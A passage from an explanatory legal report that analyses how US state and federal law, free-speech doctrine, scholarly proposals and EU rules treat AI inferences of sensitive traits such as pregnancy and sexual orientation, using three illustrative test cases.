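Judge Pamela Meyerson rejected the defense in an Illinois state court in August 2021, in a suit brought by the ACLU. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman rejected it in the federal court in Chicago the following February. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Valentine's Day Order Gives No Love to Clearview AI's First Amendment Arguments* (2022), Coleman found that making a faceprint combines speech and conduct. She therefore applied the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the case of a man who burned his draft card in protest.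 A law passes that test if:

- the state has the power to enact it
- it furthers an important government interest
- that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression
- it restricts speech no more than the interest requires

Clearview did not contest the first condition, and Coleman found that BIPA met the rest. The photographs were public, but this did not help the company because she reasoned that the faceprints Clearview made from them were not public, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Motion to Dismiss Denied in Class Action* (2022).

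These rulings help a shopper who sues over the camera in Case A, because the store also measures faces. They give much less support to a rule about guesses. JURIST's *Illinois court denies Clearview AI's motion to dismiss privacy lawsuit* (2021) reports Meyerson's view that BIPA left Clearview free to republish the photographs and to give an opinion on who was in them, and required consent only for the faceprint. "Probably gay" is closer to an opinion about someone than to a measurement of his face, so a company could cite Meyerson's reasoning against Colorado's rule. Colorado would also find the third *O'Brien* condition harder to meet, because its rule depends on what the company concludes. The state would answer that it is protecting privacy and does not object to any idea the guess expresses.

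Both rulings came from trial judges at an early stage, and neither binds other courts.

### Rules on inferring, selling and using

Vermont lost largely because its law was too narrow. Researchers, insurers, journalists and the state could use the prescription records, but drug marketers could not. Kennedy wrote that a law allowing disclosure "in only a few narrow and well-justified circumstances", as HIPAA does, would present "quite a different case". A state therefore has a stronger free-speech defense if it restricts inferences for nearly every purpose than if it restricts them only for advertising, even though the broader rule burdens companies more.

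Washington's health data law fits this description fairly well, because its consent rule applies to almost any purpose. The rule also helps the state defend the law, because Kennedy accepted that leaving the choice to individuals can protect a privacy law from challenge. But he called the choice Vermont gave doctors "contrived", because a doctor who refused consent still could not stop most other uses of the records.

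Rules about decisions are even safer from a free speech challenge. Kennedy noted that a ban on race-based hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, because the state is regulating the hiring and the effect on speech is incidental. By the same reasoning, a state could forbid a lender to refuse a loan because it inferred that the applicant was pregnant, while still allowing the lender to draw that inference.

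| Rule | Most relevant authority | State's position |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to measure a face | The Clearview rulings | Strong |
| No refusing a job or loan because of an inferred trait | The hiring example in *Sorrell* | Strong |
| Consent before inferring a listed trait, for any purpose | *Sorrell* leaves it open | Probably adequate |
| Consent before selling inferred traits | *Sorrell* | Good if the rule does not favor some buyers |
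| No using inferred traits in marketing, other uses allowed | *Sorrell* | Weak |

If a judge treated an inference as speech, the state could still try to justify its rule. For commercial speech, it must show at least that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and is drawn to achieve it. Keeping a pregnancy or sexual orientation private is an easier interest to defend than Vermont's interest in making drug companies' sales pitches less effective. The company would argue that the rule is poorly drawn, for instance because exempt employers may make the same inferences about their staff.

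States can also restrict misleading commercial speech, and Vermont never claimed that the sales pitches were false. In the earlier base-rate example, 98 of the 116 customers the retailer flagged were not pregnant. A broker that sold those names as a list of pregnant women would mislead its buyers. But a retailer that keeps the list to itself misleads nobody, so this argument supports rules on selling guesses more than rules on making them.

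Two 2025 rulings are relevant but don't decide whether states may regulate inference. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages, and treated the burden on adults as incidental. The ruling helps states defend laws that burden speech only incidentally, but it concerned access to content, not inferences about people. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit mostly declined to block a California law that requires parental consent before platforms show minors feeds based on their personal data. This case is closer because such feeds depend on predictions about the user, but the dispute was over whether the feeds were expressive, not over the predictions behind them. The Seventh Circuit's 2026 rulings on BIPA, described in the previous section, were based on the statute's wording and on Illinois law about remedies.

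### What an executive order can do to a state law

An executive order instructs federal agencies but cannot repeal or suspend a state statute. Only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized can displace state law, and judges decide whether one of them does.

President Trump's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed on December 11, gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The task force can win only by persuading a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, and companies could already make those arguments themselves.

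The order also calls for states on the list to lose some federal broadband funds, as far as federal law allows, and requires agencies to consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws. Such a promise would bind state officials, but private plaintiffs would not be parties to it, so Washington's attorney general might stop enforcing the health data law while customers kept suing under it.

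Trump also directed the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". Such a statement does not have the force of a statute. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. If it adopted one, opponents would question whether Congress gave it authority over AI models.

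Much of this may not apply to privacy statutes. The order does not define "state AI law", and its one example is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which is separate from the Colorado Privacy Act. California's regulations on automated decisions are a more likely target than a general right to see one's data. Colorado's consent rule can stop a chatbot from recording a correct guess. A company might argue that this alters truthful outputs, although the rule makes the system omit information rather than state something false.

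The order's complaint that states regulate beyond their borders is stronger against Washington's health data law, which may protect shoppers in other states. But the Supreme Court made challenges on that ground harder in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could displace state laws outright. The most direct attempt is the SECURE Data Act, an April 2026 House bill sponsored by John Joyce of Pennsylvania. It would bar states from enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", according to the bill text quoted in *SECURE Data Act* (2026) by Langworthy Watch, a site critical of one of the cosponsors. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*, an analysis for the privacy association IAPP, expect the bill to displace state consumer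 privacy laws, data broker registries and possibly some narrower statutes. The law firm Finnegan lists BIPA and Washington's health data law among the laws at risk of displacement.

"Relates to" is about the broadest wording Congress could choose, but judges have not always read it as broadly as possible. In a 1995 case about employee benefits, the Supreme Court observed that preemption would never end if they did, since everything relates to everything else. Illinois could argue that a rule about fingerprints is not a rule about consumer data in general.

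The federal privacy bill takes its definition of sensitive data from Kentucky's privacy law, according to Workforce Bulletin's *One Nation, One Privacy Law*. Kentucky's law appears to lack Colorado's rule that an inference about a listed trait is itself sensitive data. If passed, the bill would probably preempt Colorado's rule, and federal judges would have to decide whether the federal definition includes inferences.

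In other respects, the bill would strengthen some people's rights over inferred traits and weaken others'. People could delete data "provided by or obtained about" them, wording that fits inferences better than California's right to delete information collected *from* a person. A Chicago customer in Case B, who is not now covered by a comprehensive privacy law, would gain rights to see, correct and delete her pregnancy score. A Seattle customer could lose the right to sue, because the bill leaves enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, who must first give a company 45 days to fix the problem.

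The bill would also weaken consent. Speaking for the Electronic Privacy Information Center at the June hearing, Fitzgerald (2026, *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*) pointed out that the bill, unlike many state laws, does not rule out consent by accepting general terms of use. The retailer might then get consent to its pregnancy score from a paragraph in the loyalty program's terms. Fitzgerald also said that the bill's definitions of sensitive data and profiling are weaker than those in many state laws.

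Its general threshold covers companies that handle the data of more than 200,000 people a year and have at least $25 million in revenue. The chatbot company in Case C might fall below the revenue minimum. Read literally, the preemption clause would still remove the company's state duties, and the user could lose his state right to see the note without getting a federal one.

Supporters answer that companies and consumers both need one set of rules. Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act presents a uniform federal framework for digital privacy* argues that the bill mostly follows the direction states were already taking. The California Privacy Protection Agency counters that the bill would strip protections from more than 100 million Americans, according to Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky, Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026). As of late August, LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) still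 listed the bill as pending in committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a separate draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override covers laws related to AI *development*, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It might reach California's requirement to assess the risks of training emotion-recognition software on people's faces, but probably not a duty to get customers' consent before scoring them. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections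 for Three Years* (2026).

In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. Its effect on protections for inferred traits would depend on whether Congress counts a privacy statute as an AI law when a company uses a model to infer those traits. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state AI rules to survive the November elections, but thinks the elections could still lead to a federal standard.

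## Proposals to regulate the use of inferences instead of categories of data

Nearly all the rules described so far depend on how data is classified, such as whether a face scan counts as a biometric identifier or a guess about someone's religion counts as sensitive data. Some scholars argue that AI inference has made this sorting unworkable, and that the law should instead regulate what companies do with information of any kind.

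### The case against lists of sensitive data

In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the law professor Daniel Solove calls the sensitive data approach "a dead end", partly because he thinks the lists of sensitive data lack a coherent theory. The differences between states support his criticism. According to the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, in November 2025 only California treated union membership as sensitive, and only Connecticut and Oregon treated being a crime victim as sensitive.

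Solove's main argument is that a company barred from using a listed trait can often use unlisted data as a proxy for it, and that a law that also protects proxies, as under the broad reading of "revealing" described earlier, ends up protecting nearly all data. He concludes that most organizations are already breaking these laws with much of the data they hold. Colorado's inference rule avoids that result but still relies on a list of sensitive traits, so it gives no extra protection to an inference about someone's income, however much harm it does.

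Solove would instead make a company's duties proportionate to the harm and risk of what it does. Suppose one retailer shows likely pregnant customers a coupon in its app, another mails the coupon to their homes, and a third sells their scores to employers. All three hold the same data, so a list of sensitive categories treats it the same way in each case. A rule based on harm might impose few duties on the first retailer and more on the second, and forbid the third from selling the scores. The store in Case A would probably have few duties, since it uses its guesses only to choose a picture. The duties for the chatbot in Case C would depend largely on whether anyone else could see the note or the suggestions based on it.

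Someone has to estimate the harm in advance, which is difficult. The retailer does not know which customers live with a parent or partner who would react badly to a baby coupon. It also benefits from a low estimate, as does any California business that assesses its own risks under the state's rules.

Alicia Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, objects to a different feature of privacy law, its reliance on people's control over their own data. Rights to consent, access and deletion are designed for information that comes from the person it describes, but an inference also depends on data about other people. In Case B, the retailer used data from its baby registry customers to learn which purchases are associated with pregnancy, and a customer who never joined the registry had no say in that. Deleting the records of one of the 20,000 registry customers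 would barely change the model's weights, and if the customer who got the coupon deleted her own records, the model could still score her next basket. She also cannot avoid the inference by being careful about what she buys, because she cannot tell which harmless-looking purchases a model will use.

Solow-Niederman proposes that the law regulate the relationships among the people affected, the organizations that collect data and the organizations that process it to draw inferences. A state that adopted this proposal might stop a retailer from giving its registry data to a firm that builds pregnancy models for other shops, even if every registry customer had agreed. The proposal would do less for the chatbot user, because one company both collects his messages and draws inferences from them.

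The Centre for Information Policy Leadership reaches a conclusion similar to Solove's from a business perspective. It is a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, funded by the firm and the Centre's member companies. The Centre objects that classifying data as sensitive triggers stricter duties "regardless of context or scope of potential harm", and it wants duties based on the risk of harm instead.

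Companies like the Centre's members would usually estimate that risk themselves, so they would gain if their own judgment replaced a consent requirement. That interest matters to how a legislature writes the rule, though it does not make the argument wrong. Solove's approach could add duties when a company uses ordinary data in harmful ways, whereas the Centre mostly writes about the burden of inconsistent definitions and unnecessary consent.

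### The case for keeping the lists

The claim that inference has made lists of sensitive data useless is strongest if AI can infer sensitive traits from almost any data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call the resulting despair "privacy nihilism" and dispute the idea that AI can infer "everything from everything". They criticize a well-known study in which researchers paid online workers to complete a depression questionnaire and sorted them into "depressed" and "healthy" by their answers. A model then found differences in the colors of the two groups' social media photographs, which the researchers presented as markers of depression. But the model had learned to predict questionnaire answers, which are not enough for a diagnosis because clinicians also use interviews, physical examinations and medical history.

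Engelmann and Nissenbaum also describe "proxy hopping", in which a developer infers one thing in order to infer another. A developer might use a phone's motion sensor to infer that its owner is walking, then claim to infer an emotion from the style of walking. Errors can build up. If each step is right 80 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, both steps are right only 64 percent of the time. Engelmann and Nissenbaum contrast such shortcuts with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and learned from a database of protein structures that more than 50,000 biologists had been building since 1971.

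This criticism works well against the claim that every record reveals everything. It is weaker against Solove's argument, which requires only that ordinary data reveal listed traits often enough to undermine the lists. In the accuracy studies described earlier, language models inferred some traits well from everyday text. The criticism also applies better to some test cases than to others. Mood and sexual orientation are hard to define, but pregnancy is a plain medical fact, and a retailer can learn to predict it from the fairly reliable examples in a baby registry. Unsound inferences can also harm the people they describe.

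Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that inference undermines rules based on the type of data alone. They would keep the type as one consideration among five, following Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity", under which privacy means that information flows appropriately for the setting. A rule about a flow should specify:

- whom the information is about
- who sends it
- who receives it
- what type of information it is
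- on what terms it passes from one to the other

HIPAA already works somewhat like this, because it specifies who may receive health information and what they may do with it. In Case B, a customer lets the retailer record her purchases in return for discounts. If the retailer sends a diaper maker her pregnancy score, the recipient, the type of information and the terms have all changed, so her original agreement cannot justify the transfer. California's rule on consumers' reasonable expectations includes several of the same factors. The theory gives less guidance in Case C, because people have not yet agreed on what a chatbot with a memory may infer about them.

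Lists are also easier to enforce. A company can check in advance whether it is about to process data on a listed trait, and an official can often prove a violation from the company's own records. Under a rule based on harm, the official might have to prove that a score hurt or endangered someone. The best witnesses would be people whose secrets had come out, and many would not want to testify. BIPA sets fixed damages, so people who sue under it don't have to prove this kind of harm.

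Legislators can combine the two approaches, as Nevada's health data law does with a listed subject and a test of how the company uses the data.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford made a more specific proposal in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They were writing about European law, which they thought gave people too little control over what companies conclude about them. Their right would apply to high-risk inferences, such as those that damage someone's privacy or reputation, and predictions that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. A company would have to justify such an inference beforehand by explaining:

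1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the company's purpose
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable

The person could later challenge an inference as unreasonable.

The retailer in Case B would have to disclose its error rate, and in the earlier base-rate example, most of the customers it flags are not pregnant. It could reply that its flags are far better than chance and reliable enough for sending coupons. It would have more trouble explaining why grocery purchases are an acceptable basis for guessing that someone is pregnant.

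The chatbot company would be in a worse position because it would have to defend using requests for recipes and travel ideas as evidence of sexual orientation, which comes close to defending a stereotype. It also could not show that its guesses were reliable without learning the orientation of a large group of users. The store in Case A would probably have nothing to justify, because a guess about an anonymous shopper's mood does little harm to her privacy and affects only which picture she sees.

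A retailer can satisfy the third requirement more easily by improving its model, but a correct guess exposes a real secret. People with secrets would therefore have to rely on the first two requirements, and a regulator or court would have to decide case by case what is "acceptable" under them. An American version would also face the free-speech objections described in the previous section, since the state would be judging whether a company's conclusions were reasonable. No state appears to have adopted one.

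### Bans on particular inferences

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use a person's biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

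A ban protects people even if they do not know about an inference or have consented to it. This matters most at work, where employees may feel unable to refuse. The European act also avoids the dispute in Illinois courts over whether biometric data must be able to identify someone, because its definition has no such requirement. The emotion ban is partly a response to scientific concerns, described in the act's preamble, about whether systems can reliably read emotions, which people express differently across cultures and situations.

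If the three test cases took place in Paris, however, neither ban would stop them:

- The store in Case A estimates shoppers' moods, and the emotion ban protects workers and students. Age and sex are not among the traits that the biometric ban lists. The act does require the store to tell people that it is using such a system on them.
- The retailer in Case B uses purchases, which are not biometric data.
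- The chatbot in Case C uses text. If it had guessed the user's sexual orientation from his profile photograph, the ban would probably apply.

The last example shows how much the European bans depend on categories of data, since the same guess about the same man is legal or illegal based on its source. A company can respond by switching sources. Similarly, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, call centers may track their customers' anger but not their employees'.

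If a state copied the ban, it would affect employers more than shops. The guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace, so software could no longer score job applicants' emotions in video interviews. But a vendor could try to relabel its scores as measures of personality, which is not an emotion. Systems that detect fatigue, such as cameras that watch truck drivers for drowsiness, would remain legal because the act does not treat fatigue as an emotion.

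### Illinois's rule on AI in employment

Anti-discrimination law lets companies make inferences but restricts how they act on them. Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" because of a protected trait, such as religion, age, disability, sexual orientation or pregnancy. The provision, quoted in Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024), also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait. The definition of AI is broad, covering any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions", according to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*.

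The word "effect" lets the Illinois rule cover discrimination that sensitive data rules usually miss. Suppose an employer buys applicants' shopping records and trains a model to predict who will stay for two years. The model learns to give lower scores to people who buy unscented lotion and mineral supplements, without computing a pregnancy score. Under most readings of a comprehensive privacy law, nobody has inferred a pregnancy, so no sensitive data exists. The employer still faces liability under the Illinois rule if the model screens out pregnant applicants, whatever its output is called. The act's definition of unlawful discrimination also covers a person's "actual or perceived" traits, so an employer that rejects a woman because software wrongly labeled her pregnant cannot use the mistake as a defense.

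But proving a discriminatory effect requires data. Suppose the software advances 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women. Under long-standing federal guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is usually evidence of a discriminatory effect, and the women's rate here is three-fifths of the men's. Employers that record applicants' sex, as many do, can make this calculation. But few employers know which applicants are gay or newly pregnant. To test for effects on those groups, an employer would have to ask applicants or estimate the traits, and estimating them would create the sensitive guesses that privacy law tries to prevent.

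Employers must also tell people when they use AI in these decisions. The Illinois Department of Human Rights announced proposed rules on these notices in May (*Artificial Intelligence in Employment*, 2026). A notice may help an applicant suspect that software rejected her, which is often the hardest part of bringing a claim.

The rule would not change the outcome of any of the three test cases, because none of them involves a decision about a job. Case A would come closer to being covered if the store used the camera on its own staff and gave the best shifts to those who looked cheerful. Even then, the rule would apply only if the software's scores put a protected group at a disadvantage, for instance by rating older workers as annoyed, and not if the software misread everyone equally badly.

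### Colorado's rewritten AI law

Colorado tried to apply a similar idea far beyond employment. Its 2024 law would have required the developers and users of certain AI systems to take care to avoid discrimination in areas such as lending, housing and health care, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. On April 27, 2026, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

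The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) relies on notice and explanation instead. It applies when software materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. The company must give notice that it uses such software and, if the decision goes against the person, explain the software's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can then ask how to correct wrong facts and ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

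The new law covers more people than Colorado's privacy law in some respects, since it protects employees and job applicants. It also applies to companies of any size and to software that only guides or assists a human decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's rules, by contrast, apply only if the software substantially replaces human judgment.

Colorado's new law gives little help against the inference itself, because the right to correct facts does not extend to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". In the earlier example, a landlord's software inferred from an applicant's late-night shopping that he was unemployed. The applicant would learn that software had influenced the rejection and could ask where its data came from. If someone else's shopping record had been attributed to him, he could have it corrected. The landlord could refuse to change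 the label "unemployed" on the grounds that it is a prediction, although the applicant could answer that whether he has a job today is a fact. He might do better by requesting human review or by using the separate right of correction in the Colorado Privacy Act, which the new law leaves in place.

Legislators left discrimination claims to the state's existing civil rights law, with some additions. Courts must divide fault between the company that built the software and the company that used it, and neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. This could matter to a small landlord who doesn't know how his rented screening software produces its results.

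The new law covers none of the three test cases. It excludes marketing, which includes choosing a picture for a screen and mailing coupons. It also excludes chatbots that give information and recommendations, as long as nobody intends them for a covered decision and their terms of use forbid using them for one. If the retailer sold its pregnancy scores to a lender, and the lender used them to turn down a loan, the law would apply to the lender's decision but not to the retailer's guess. A customer whom no lender had refused would have no rights under the law.

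The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it is unclear when the state will be able to enforce it. In June, LawFuel reported that the court's order also covers the replacement law and lasts until 14 days after the judge rules on a request by xAI to block enforcement. xAI does not have to make that request until the state has finished its rules.

Those rules were still in draft in the fall. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least 12 more months after the final rules. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and Crenshaw objected that this statement would not be binding. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules.

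Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem first. Legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need two-fifths of an additional employee.
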